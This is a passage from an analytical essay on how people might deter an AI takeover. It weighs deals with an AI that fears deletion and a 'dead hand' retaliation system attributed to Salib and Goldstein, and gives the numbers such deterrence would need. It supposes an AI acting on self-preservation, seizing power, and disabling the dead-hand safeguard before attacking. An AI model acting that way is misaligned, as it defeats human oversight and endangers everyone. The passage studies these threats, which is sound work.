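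The majority can reduce this advantage by controlling access to such technologies. It could also offer a deal to an AI that is reckless only because it expects to be deleted. If the AI doesn't care what survives, neither deals nor threats will work, and the majority has to rely on defence and finding the AI early.

Humans could make threats of their own. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand", an automatic system that would destroy things the AI wants if the AI took over. The system would have to destroy a great deal to deter an attack. If an AI has a 10% chance of winning and values peace only 1% as much as the whole world, the system would have to wipe out nine tenths of the value of victory.

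People who had already lost might not want to carry out the threat, especially if the AI offered to let them live. An automatic system would avoid this problem, but it could go off by accident, and the AI would try to disable it before attacking. Much of what humans could destroy is also replaceable. If wrecking every chip factory and data centre delayed an AI by ten years, an AI with plans for the next million years would lose only a thousandth of a percent of that time. The threat would work better on an AI that needed those factories soon or couldn't rebuild them without people.
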